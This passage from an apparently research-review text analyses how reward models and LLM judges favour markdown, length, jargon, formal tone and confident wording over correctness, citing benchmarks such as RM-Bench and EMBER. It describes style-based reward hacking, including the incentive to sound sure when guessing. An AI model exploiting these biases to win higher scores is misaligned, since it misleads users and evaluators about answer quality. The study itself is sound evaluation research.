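Even so, the formula predicts a loss of 2 points where the study found none, so the starting point may not explain everything. Another difference is that Wu and colleagues reworded the prompt as well as the answers. A reward model has to judge whether an answer fits its question, and rewording the question may slightly change its meaning. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of 24 reward models that includes reworded versions of its prompts, found a trade-off between accuracy and consistency. Models that output a score balanced the two best, while the trade-off was sharper for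 models that write out their judgement.

The two benchmarks also differ in who wrote the answers. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, point out that builders of reward model benchmarks often take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. The better answers then tend to share a style, and a reward model can do well by recognising it. When Llama-3-70B paraphrases both answers, it makes their styles more like its own, and so harder to tell apart. On Personalized RewardBench, one model wrote both answers in every pair, so paraphrasing had less stylistic difference to remove.

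If that is the main reason, paraphrasing took away a shortcut more than it confused the reward models, and their original 90 percent overstated their ability. Rewording only the answers on RewardBench, and then only the prompts, would help separate these explanations.

Ma and colleagues present two simple classifiers as further evidence that style doesn't reveal which of their answers is preferred. They trained one on the frequencies of function words such as "the" and "of", and the other on features such as sentence length and punctuation. Neither picked the preferred answer more than 65 percent of the time. But the six reward models picked it only 60 to 68 percent of the time, so style alone predicted the preferred answer nearly as well as the reward models did with the whole answer. This doesn't show that the reward models relied on style, because the classifiers had the advantage of training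 on pairs from the same benchmark.

### Paraphrase and spacing in LLM judges

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) reports a small comparison of how LLM judges grade paraphrased and reformatted texts. Ludwick and Hsiao compared this toolkit's fixed list of tests with SANE. Dev and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with about ten texts per test. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the texts, lengthened them, or changed only their spacing by adding blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. The judges also graded unchanged copies, which gives a baseline for random variation.

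The table shows how often the judges gave the expected score, averaged over the four judges. The spacing column gives the range over three separate tests.

| Material | Unchanged copy | Paraphrase | Changed spacing | Longer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays, marked 1 to 6 | 38% | 60% | 35–53% | 43% |
| Harmful content, yes or no (HarmBench) | 68% | 72% | 50–62% | 77% |
| Security-related misuse, yes or no (FORTRESS) | 83% | 58% | 73–83% | 65% |

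Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting disrupt judges more than changes in wording, but the results for unchanged copies cast doubt on this. On the essays, the judges gave the expected mark to 60 percent of the paraphrases but only 38 percent of the unchanged copies. Paraphrasing an essay can hardly make its mark more predictable, so most of that 22-point difference must be noise. The only drop of similar size is for paraphrases on FORTRESS, which is evidence against the conclusion. However, the results of the spacing tests on HarmBench are 7 to 18 points below the baseline, which is consistent with the conclusion.

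Most of the figures rest on about 40 verdicts, so sampling error alone is around 15 points either way. The total error is probably larger, because all four judges graded the same few texts. The clearest result in the table may be the 38 percent. A judge that marks essays on a six-point scale is so inconsistent that a modest effect of wording would be very hard to detect.

### Layout that differs between two answers

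Wu and colleagues found that putting spaces around every punctuation mark, in the prompt and in both answers, lowered reward models' accuracy by at most about 2 points. But both answers had the same odd spacing, so any effect on their scores largely cancels when the grader ranks them.

In every mathematics item in RewardBench, the right solution puts its final result in a box, and the wrong one puts it under the heading "Answer". Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. The Skywork 8B model's score fell from 95 to 73 percent, while InternLM2-20B's didn't fall at all. Skywork, a leading reward model, was therefore getting a good part of its mathematics score from the box. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) adds that this quirk favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4, and that scores on RewardBench are already close to the ceiling.

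RM-Bench makes this kind of mismatch systematic. Liu, Yao and colleagues collected 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, including the wrong ones, so the author's style gives little away. In the chat items, for example, the wrong answer is the right one with a factual error inserted. (On safety prompts, "right" means refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one that sounds alarming.)

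Each answer has three versions. The first is detailed and formatted in markdown. GPT-4o removed the markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarised that version to make a concise one. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons.

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed, plain | Wrong: detailed, markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
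| **Right: detailed, plain** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right: detailed, markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

The easy score is the average accuracy over the three comparisons in which the right answer is more elaborate. The normal score covers comparisons in which the two answers match in style, and the hard score covers those in which the wrong answer is more elaborate. A reward model whose scores depend only on content should do about equally well on all three. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, one that relies on length or markdown will do well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones.

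In one example from the paper, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66, higher than the correct sentence's.

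In 2024, Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The best on average, an earlier version of the Skywork 8B model, scored 89.0 percent on easy comparisons, 74.7 on normal ones and 46.6 on hard ones, where the wrong answer was more elaborate. Guessing would score 50 percent. On hard comparisons in mathematics and code, the model scored 28.4 and 30.7 percent, so it usually preferred the wrong answer.

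These scores reflect differences in length and content as well as layout. The concise chat answers average 40 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so the concise version must leave out a great deal of content. Some users might reasonably prefer a long answer with one mistake to a single correct sentence. Only the comparisons between the plain and markdown versions come close to testing layout alone, and even those versions differ in more than layout. For correct answers to safety prompts, the markdown version averages 385 tokens and the plain one 172, so GPT-4o evidently removed more than formatting symbols. A low hard score does show that elaboration outweighs correctness in a reward model's scoring, but not how much of that is due to layout.

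Some recent reward models do far better.

| Reward model | Reported in | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 2025 | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with AdaJudge | 2026 | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 71.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2026 | – | – | at least 78.4 | 92.8 |

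RM-R1, whose results appear in *ReasonGRM* (2025), writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its hard score is 30 points higher than the 2024 leader's, but its easy score is about the same. SOLAR did worst when the right answer was the more elaborate one, so it seems to have the opposite bias, toward plainer answers.

The last row comes from *Skill-RM* (2026), which, like *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), reports only averages over the difficulty levels. Neither gives the hard score, which is the main reason to use RM-Bench, but a high average sets a lower limit on it. The average is the mean of the three scores, and the easy and normal scores cannot exceed 100, so an average of 92.8 requires a hard score of at least 3 × 92.8 − 200 = 78.4. The limit is less useful for a middling average. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, another model in the same comparison, averages 82.6,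 so its hard score could be as low as 47.8.

Newer reward models aren't always better, either. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) trained small reward models on about 40,000 human preferences and added a module that combines evidence from different parts of an answer. With Qwen3-8B as the base, the hard score is still only 43. With the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, the module looks like an improvement if judged only by the average, which rose from 58.0 to 59.8, but the hard score fell from 34.7 to 21.1.

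A model with a high hard score can also have a preference about layout. The score shows that the model usually favours correctness over elaboration when the two conflict. Equivalent answers don't differ in correctness, so even a slight preference can decide the result. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter model from the same Skywork V2 series favoured bold type.

### Markdown against the same content in prose

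*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five LLM judges on pairs of answers with the same content. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, from mathematics to creative writing, once in markdown and once in plain prose. Each judge compared the two versions in both orders and could declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. It ranges from −1 to +1, and a judge with no preference would score zero.

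Four of the judges strongly preferred markdown: Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.76), Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.72), Claude Sonnet 4 (+0.68) and Llama 3.3 70B (+0.40). GPT-4o showed almost no preference (+0.10). The order of the answers can't explain these results, because the scores average over both orders, and when the judges compared identical answers, their preference for either position was 0.04 or less. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and newer models have since overtaken these judges.

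The preference depended heavily on the topic. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time, for a score of +1.00. On creative writing, Gemini's score fell to +0.25 and Claude's to zero, while GPT-4o leaned towards prose at −0.45. This pattern makes some sense, because headings and lists can help a reader follow a calculation but rarely improve a story. Soumik accepts that the judges may be responding to a real gain in readability on technical questions.

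Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. They picked markdown 57 percent of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges picked it between 73 and 97 percent of the time, and GPT-4o picked it 53 percent of the time. Llama's 73 percent understates its preference for markdown, because most of its other verdicts were ties and it chose prose only once.

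There were only two human readers, and one of them designed the study. They agreed on only 53 percent of the pairs, hardly more than chance, which suggests that the choice often didn't matter much to them. Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 points, so the true human figure could be as high as 70 percent. The two Gemini models and Claude would still be well above that, but Llama would not. The sample is also too small to divide by topic, so it can't show whether people share the judges' preference for markdown in mathematics, where it is strongest. The Gemini models and Claude seem likely to favor markdown too much, but how much is uncertain.

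### Length

Soumik tested length separately, using 50 pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded a short answer without adding new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. On the same scale, with positive scores for the longer answer, Llama scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude −0.12, but 50 pairs are too few to distinguish such small values from zero, so neither showed a clear preference. All three judges that preferred longer answers also preferred markdown, but Claude strongly preferred markdown without a clear preference for length. Length and layout therefore need separate tests. RM-Bench's hard score mixes the two, so it can't show which one a grader is responding to.

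Another 25 pairs compared a complete answer of about 485 words with a version that stopped after about 180. The longer answer was better in these pairs, and the five judges chose it between 88 and 100 percent of the time. A correction that simply took points off for length would also push these verdicts toward the worse answer.

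## Technical vocabulary, subject field and genre

Specialists tend to use technical words and also to be right, so a reward model that learns from people's choices could learn to reward technical vocabulary even where it adds nothing. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where jargon was one of the five features they studied.

### The jargon experiment

The experiment used 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer with "domain-specific terminology and advanced jargon", and then rewrote that version in words a non-expert would easily understand. The two rewrites formed the pair, following the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues.

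Four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored both versions. All four were trained on Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked the better version or called a tie. For each pair, three people from Prolific, an online panel, did the same and also had to explain their choice.

On average, the reward models preferred the jargon-laden version in 47.5 percent of pairs. People preferred it in 20.9 percent, which matches 19 of the 91 pairs that had a clear majority. The reward models therefore chose jargon much more often than people did, though they still slightly favoured the plain version.

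The paper's headline figures are averages over all five features. They show a preference for the altered answer (skew) in more than 60 percent of cases and disagreement with the human majority (miscalibration) in about 39 percent. These averages make it easy to miss that jargon has a lower skew and a higher miscalibration, above 50 percent for the reward models.

Miscalibration above 50 percent sounds worse than guessing, so it's worth working out what guessing would give. If a reward model picks the jargon version 47.5 percent of the time, regardless of what people think of the particular pair, the expected rate of disagreement is

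0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 0.485

or 48.5 percent. The observed figure is a little higher than that. On these pairs, then, the reward models' choices gave essentially no information about which version people would like. A rule of always preferring the plain version would have disagreed with people only 20.9 percent of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the LLM judges disagreed most with people on length and vagueness, while the reward models did so on vagueness and jargon. Jargon therefore looks like more of a problem for reward models, but the experiment can't show why, since the two groups also differ in their underlying models and, almost certainly, in size.

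### A slight tilt in the training data

To look for a cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model label which answers in 2,500 Skywork training pairs contained jargon. When only one answer had jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4 percent of the time. The corresponding figure for lists was 65.5 percent. The jargon figure may not differ reliably from an even split, depending on how many pairs had jargon in only one answer. With 500 such pairs, the margin of error would be 4.4 points, which just reaches 50 percent.

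Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a slight preference in the data can become a consistent one in a reward model's scores. Suppose jargon were the only difference between two answers that the model could detect. To predict that people choose the jargon version 54.4 percent of the time, the model has to score it higher by log(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. This small bonus accurately reflects the data, but when two answers match in everything except jargon, it makes the jargon version win 100 percent of the time. In an ordinary comparison, where the answers may differ in accuracy and completeness by a point or two on the reward model's scale, an extra 0.18 would rarely change the winner.

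The skew of the four reward models was far below 100 percent, so some other learned preference must have counteracted their preference for jargon. This may have been a preference for answers whose wording fits a simply worded question, but that is a guess.

People chose jargon 54 percent of the time in the training data but 21 percent of the time in the experiment. To explain the difference, Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the rewrites isolate the jargon and make it more noticeable, whereas in natural answers it occurs alongside other features. If the answers with jargon were often better informed, people may have chosen them for the information. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to be roughly neutral about jargon, which is reasonable for natural answers but wrong when someone has added the jargon for no purpose. The paper also reports that a feature's presence correlates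 at +0.36 with the reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's, but these are again averages over five features. Retraining on pairs in which the jargon version loses reduced the model's skew toward jargon by about 26 points.

### Are the two versions equivalent?

The experiment depends on both versions making the same claims, and there is reason to doubt that they do. GPT-4o was instructed to change nothing else when it lengthened an answer. Its instructions for adding or removing jargon did not include this restriction, and instead specified a new audience of technically proficient readers or non-experts, respectively.

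In the paper's example, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" becomes a sentence in which physical activity, among other things, "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". The new version adds a mechanism, the breakdown of fat in fat cells, and describes returning to a healthy weight instead of maintaining one. A physiologist would also be unlikely to write it. People who reject this sentence may therefore be objecting to bad technical prose rather than to technical prose in general.

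Additions like this are common when a language model changes the voice of a text. For *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), a model wrote 3,000 retellings of clinical cases as patients might describe them, and other models listed any information that the original did not contain or imply. The strictest of the three audits found only eight cases with no clinically relevant addition in either of the two more strongly marked voices. Retelling a case is a looser task than swapping vocabulary, so the jargon pairs probably changed less in content.

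*Content vs. Form* (2026), a study of essay scores and social background, uses stricter prompts that forbid any change to ideas, arguments or examples. It also includes a neutral rewrite with no target style, which shows how much rewriting alone changes the score.

### Whose preference counts?

In the jargon experiment, Bharadwaj and colleagues relied on a panel of fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain to judge the answers. The panelists had passed Prolific's test for AI-related tasks but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. The researchers judged the answers to the vagueness questions themselves, because those questions concerned research on language technology and judging the answers often required specialist knowledge.

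A lay panel is a sensible standard for questions from the general public but a poor one for a pharmacist's question about a drug interaction, where the exact term may be the most useful part of the answer and a lay reader can't tell whether it's right. Lay and expert raters may also receive different criteria. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients rated medical answers for ease of understanding, trustworthiness and supportive tone, while medical professionals rated them for clinical accuracy, appropriate style and precise language. Replacing a precise term with an everyday one could easily raise the patients' ratings and lower the professionals'.

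The panel's votes were also closely divided. The published agreement rate for jargon is 77.3 percent, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. That implies that about 29 of the 91 verdicts were unanimous, while random voting would have produced about 23. The panel clearly leaned towards plain language overall, by 72 pairs to 19, but its verdict on any single pair is much less certain. Miscalibration depends on those single verdicts, so the difference in skew, 47.5 percent against 20.9, is stronger evidence than the miscalibration figure.

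### Technical detail in a worse answer

A preference for technical wording does more harm when it makes a worse answer win. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested for this with pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash remove specific details and complex terms from the better answer and add them to the worse one. The researchers kept only the 362 pairs in which a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still agreed with the human choice. They then measured the share of a grader's initially correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewrite.

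| Grader | Type | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | LLM judge | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 1.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LLM judge | 10.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Reward model | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 38.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | LLM judge | 45.5% |
| Auto-J-13B | LLM judge with special training | 75.1% |

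The jargon experiment also tested two of these graders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever changed a correct verdict, while the v0.2 Skywork model did so nearly a fifth of the time. This fits the earlier finding that jargon is more of a problem for reward models than for strong general-purpose judges. Skywork's second-generation model changes correct verdicts less than half as often as its predecessor, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to more and better training data. However, LLM judges differ from one another much more than they typically differ from reward models, so the choice of judge matters more than the choice between a judge and a reward model.

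These effects are not due to jargon alone, because the feature, which Zhou and colleagues call concreteness, also includes numbers and other specifics, which are often useful. Removing them from the better answer makes it worse, so some of the changed verdicts may be defensible. The filter should have caught most of those cases, but it relied on one LLM judge.

### Technical register in research papers

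The most direct recent test uses scientific papers, which LLM judges now review in large numbers. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two language models rewrite each of 120 submissions to a machine learning conference in several ways. One pair of rewrites made the technical register either more formal and explicit or plainer. Another pair made the vocabulary and sentence structure either more sophisticated or simpler. Five AI reviewers then rated every version on a scale up to 10.

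| Rewrite | Average change from the original |
|---|---|
| More technical register | +0.142 |
| Plainer register | +0.034 |
| More sophisticated vocabulary and syntax | +0.017 |
| Simpler vocabulary and syntax | +0.006 |

The AI reviewers scored the technical versions about 0.11 points higher than the plainer ones, and they scored sophisticated and simple language almost the same. By comparison, changing how much a paper emphasized its reported results made a difference of 0.59 points.

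The averages combine scores from models that disagreed. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the plainer versions 0.14 to 0.23 points below the originals, regardless of which model rewrote them or what instructions it had. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini scored them above the originals every time. Li and colleagues also tried stricter instructions that told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the difference between technical and plainer versions stayed at about 0.11.

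These results have two limits. First, the rewriting models could reorganise text and revise captions, and "more explicit" may mean that a version stated something the original had left implicit. Second, even the plainer versions were still machine learning papers, so the test covers a narrow range of technical writing, much smaller than the difference between a journal article and a patient leaflet.

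Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, controlled the content more tightly. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers with a broader or narrower range of vocabulary and phrasing, under rules that protected the scientific content. They checked that the technical terms remained and that the facts matched the original. The effects on AI reviewers were small and varied between models, which agrees with the near-zero result for vocabulary above. However, the rewrites were mild, so a small effect would be expected. Across all the kinds of rewrites in the study, 57 to 80 percent of sentences stayed identical.

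When a reward model seems to reward expertise, it may sometimes be rewarding formality. *RewardExplainer* found that RM-Mistral-7B favoured polished language, and illustrates this with a change from "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%", which adds no technical terms. The model also favoured friendly, conversational framing, so its preferences don't form a simple scale from casual to expert.

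### Medical answers

No published test appears to hold the claims of a medical answer fixed, change clinical wording to lay wording, and measure the effect on a grader's score. The closest study, *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), varies the question instead. It pairs technical and plain questions about treatments from 368 systematic reviews, and a physician and a health communication expert helped review the plain terms. The technical questions contained more jargon, as intended, with a median score of 4.52 on an automatic measure, compared with 3.83 for the plain ones. This design can show whether a chatbot answers patients and doctors differently, but not how a grader scores the two kinds of answer.

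Indirect evidence is easier to find. For *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, physicians and an LLM judge scored the same answers. The judge gave higher scores, by 22 percentage points for one of the models, and the rank correlation between its scores and the physicians' was only 0.53 over 600 answers. The paper attributes this to a preference for fluent, wordy and confident text. That may be correct, but a judge with too little medical knowledge would also score answers too high, because it would miss errors. A judge's mistakes can inflate scores even if it has no preference for style. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, describes judges that overestimated a model's performance because they confused chronic diagnoses with newly inferred ones.

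If graders do reward clinical wording, language models' answers are likely to benefit. In a 2026 competition on answering questions from clinical notes, the answers from one entry, *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, matched clinicians' answers in length but were 3.2 school grade levels harder to read. Their words averaged 6.1 characters, compared with 5.4 for the clinicians. Whether this makes the answers less useful is unknown, because the competition's automatic measures can't determine it.

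Plain wording can also reduce accuracy. In *RephQA* (2025), training models with a reward for readability made their answers to public health questions much easier to read but often less accurate. A grader that prefers the technical answer may be responding to what the plain one left out. A proper test therefore needs plain versions that experts have checked for accuracy. In *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), annotators rated plain-language versions of 40 medical abstracts separately for simplicity and for accuracy, including completeness. Researchers could give graders the versions that scored well on accuracy alongside the original abstracts.

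The test would also have to specify the reader, because medical grading instructions differ in how they treat wording. The guidelines in *HealMed* (2026) accept common lay terms if they preserve the correct meaning. The judge's prompt in *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026) penalises dense technical language that a typical patient would struggle with. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives its lowest audience mark for using jargon with a lay patient or oversimplifying for a clinician. Under the last two, a score gap between clinical and lay wording can be intended.

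### Law and school subjects

There also seems to be no test of how graders score the same legal answer in legal and everyday wording. Some legal evaluations explicitly reward legal wording. For a Polish exam in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), for example, GPT-4o gave separate marks for legal terminology and formal style. It isn't clear that experts want more legal wording. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), on machine-written contract clauses, cites a 2023 study by Martínez, Mollica and Gibson titled *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese*. Equivalent legal and everyday versions of an answer would be hard to write, because a term such as "consideration" has a settled meaning in contract law that no everyday word carries.

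*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares grading in mathematics, programming and essays. Both models it tested deducted the most marks for informal wording in every subject, even mathematics, where informal wording doesn't make a correct solution wrong.

In physics, *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) compares automated scores with experts' scores. The students wrote the explanations themselves, so weak language and weak understanding often occurred together. Comparing the two scores for each explanation partly separates the effect of language from that of understanding, but only if the language didn't influence the experts' scores too.

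### Essay, dialogue and story

There is less evidence on genre than on technical vocabulary or subject field. No published study seems to compare graders' scores for the same content written as an essay, a dialogue and a story. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) comes closest, with a benchmark of human preferences between pairs of texts in several genres. On average, LLM judges agreed with the human choice 53.9 percent of the time and reward models 58.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The best reward model, which writes out its reasoning, reached 81.8 percent in English.

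Accuracy varied widely between genres, especially for the judges, and the paper infers that they rely on superficial markers of genre. But the content also differed between genres, so some may have contained harder choices. When average accuracy is this close to 50 percent, chance alone will also make a judge look better in one genre than another. The request can also change a judge's preferences, as it did for markdown in Soumik's comparison.

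A direct test would be difficult to build because turning the blood pressure answer into a story adds new content. The writer has to invent someone who takes up walking, stops, and finds that the benefit fades, and a reader could reasonably value those events or find them a waste of time. At most, a researcher could make sure that every version contains the same facts about exercise and ask the grader to score only those facts.

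## Formality, tone and expressed confidence

The tenor of a chatbot's answer includes how formal, warm and confident it sounds. Making an answer casual need not change its facts. Expressed confidence is harder to classify as style or content, because "I'm not sure" also tells the reader how much to trust the rest of the answer.

### Formal against casual wording

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* tests casual wording most directly. The researchers wrote one correct answer, in standard academic English, to each of 60 questions, split equally between mathematics, Python programming and essay prompts. They then rewrote each answer in slang, keeping the reasoning the same. For example, a step in an equation begins "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored both versions from 1 to 10, and were told to judge only the content and not to penalise informal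 language.

Slang lowered the essay marks by 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen. Spelling and grammar mistakes, which the researchers added to separate copies, lowered the marks by only 0.60 and 0.30. These changes had little effect outside essays. Most deductions in programming were close to zero, and Llama's 0.35-point deduction for slang in mathematics could easily be chance. The paper describes slang as the most heavily penalised style in every subject, but Qwen's largest deduction in mathematics was 0.40, for non-native phrasing.

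The standardised effect of 4.25 for the essays Llama graded looks very large. With a mean gap of 1.90 points, it implies that the gaps had a standard deviation of only about 0.45. Because Llama gave whole-number marks, at least 16 of the 20 essays must have lost exactly 2 points. Llama seems to have made a flat deduction for casual writing, whatever the essay argued.

The researchers wrote both the answers and the slang versions themselves, and nobody else checked that the arguments were still as strong after rewriting. Slang can weaken an argument more easily than a line of algebra, so the rewriting could explain some of the difference between subjects. Most teachers would also mark an essay down for slang, but both models did so despite instructions not to.

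In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) used answers to questions about values, such as whether family is important. GPT-4o rewrote each answer in 16 styles, covering every combination of long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or unconfident, and warm or cold. Four LLM judges and two Skywork reward models then compared answers that took the same stance. Without information about the user, the graders tended to favour long, hard-to-read and cold versions, though the preference for coldness was significant for only some graders.

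Ghate and colleagues treat cold and formal as one style, but a letter of condolence can be both formal and warm, so their results are weaker evidence about formality than they seem. They also kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 always picked the intended answer when given the relevant values and styles, so the contrasts are probably sharper than in ordinary answers.

Two answers may get the same mark out of 10 even when a judge would pick one over the other in a direct comparison. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model add a few neutral, scholarly terms to answers, which seven judges then marked from 1 to 10. The study tested seven kinds of surface change, including this one, and many of the altered answers got the same mark as before. When marks did change, unfavourable cues lowered them more than favourable cues raised them. A casual tone may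 likewise lower marks more than a scholarly tone raises them, but the unfavourable cues included crude ones, such as labelling the answer as the work of an old model.

No published test seems to isolate politeness in the answer itself. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) varied the politeness of the instructions given to eight LLM judges, which rated how relevant passages were to search queries. Tone had little effect on most judges, and where it did matter, it mainly changed how lenient they were. The largest average change on a standard 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality was 0.011.

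The evidence that LLM judges mark down casual wording is fairly strong for essays, but it comes from two models released in 2024. The evidence for other kinds of answer is limited. Evidence on reward models is even more limited and partly contradictory, since the model that *RewardExplainer* examined favoured both polished language and friendly framing.

### Markers of certainty and doubt

Linguists call phrases such as "I am confident that" and "I'm not sure, but" epistemic markers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that adds these markers to answers already labeled correct or incorrect. It uses the 20 markers of certainty and the 20 of doubt that language models produced most often. GPT-4o inserted the markers, and people corrected results that read unnaturally.

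In the first part of the benchmark, the judges grade answers against a reference. The table shows how often five judges accepted correct answers that GPT-4 wrote.

| Judge | No marker | Marker of certainty | Marker of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
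| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |

Most judges accepted plain answers most often, confident ones slightly less often and doubtful ones least often. The exception was GPT-4-turbo, which accepted slightly more answers when they expressed doubt. The paper concludes that more capable judges are less sensitive to expressions of confidence or doubt. That holds for the two Llama models, but GPT-4o lost 19 points when answers expressed doubt, while Llama-3-70B lost only 3. The size of the drop also depends on the answers being judged, since GPT-4o lost only 6.6 points on correct answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

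The judges were more likely to mark an answer incorrect when it expressed doubt, whether it was right or wrong. Their results on wrong answers therefore improved without better judgement. GPT-4o rejected 82.1 percent of GPT-4's wrong answers when they had no marker and 88.6 percent when they expressed doubt.

Nine people did the same task on 100 items, three for each version. Their accuracy was 87.3 percent with no marker, 87.3 with certainty and 87.0 with doubt. Since the task was only to check an answer against a reference, this similar accuracy supports treating the judges' reaction as a mistake. It doesn't show that people like direct and hedged answers equally well. Some of the markers are close to refusals. One answer opens with "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" before giving one, and a judge could plausibly count that as not answering.

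In the second part, judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. When only the correct response expressed doubt, accuracy fell from 93.3 to 88.3 percent for GPT-4o, from 77.0 to 46.8 percent for Llama-3-8B, and by 16.5 percentage points for Llama-3-70B.

Markers of doubt affected Llama-3-70B's judgments much more when it compared two chatbots' responses to ordinary instructions. It preferred GPT-4o's responses to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6 percent of the time. Adding markers of doubt to GPT-4o's responses cut that to 22.8 percent. Both responses could be right here, so there was often no error to outweigh the hedge. These judges are now several generations old, and the figures may not apply to current ones.

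### Doubt and reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions from four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Four of the models were near the top of the rankings, including three Skywork V2 models, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. The test replaced "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" without changing the answer itself.

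When the hedge was on the correct answer, accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 percent on average. When both versions were wrong, every model preferred the direct one. Fein and colleagues set out how a reward model that is competent at the task should rank the four cases:

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

Here r is the score, C a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U an expression of uncertainty. A direct correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged incorrect one, and a direct incorrect one.

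A fixed penalty or bonus for hedging cannot produce this order, because a penalty puts the hedged wrong answer below the direct wrong one and a bonus puts the hedged correct answer above the direct correct one. The hedge must either have no effect or lower the scores of correct answers and raise those of wrong ones. The five reward models lowered the score in both cases, so a hedged correct answer scored below a direct wrong one whenever the penalty was larger than the score difference between correct and wrong answers.

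The ideal order also gives a chatbot a reason to be honest about what it doesn't know. Let a hedge cost *a* points when the answer is right and gain *b* points when it is wrong. If the chatbot has a probability *p* of being right, hedging changes its expected score by

(1 − p)b − pa

which is positive when p is below b/(a + b). With a = 1 and b = 3, hedging pays whenever the chatbot is less than 75 percent sure. For the reward models in the test, *b* was typically negative, because hedging a wrong answer lowered its score too. With such scores, a chatbot does better by sounding sure even when it is guessing.

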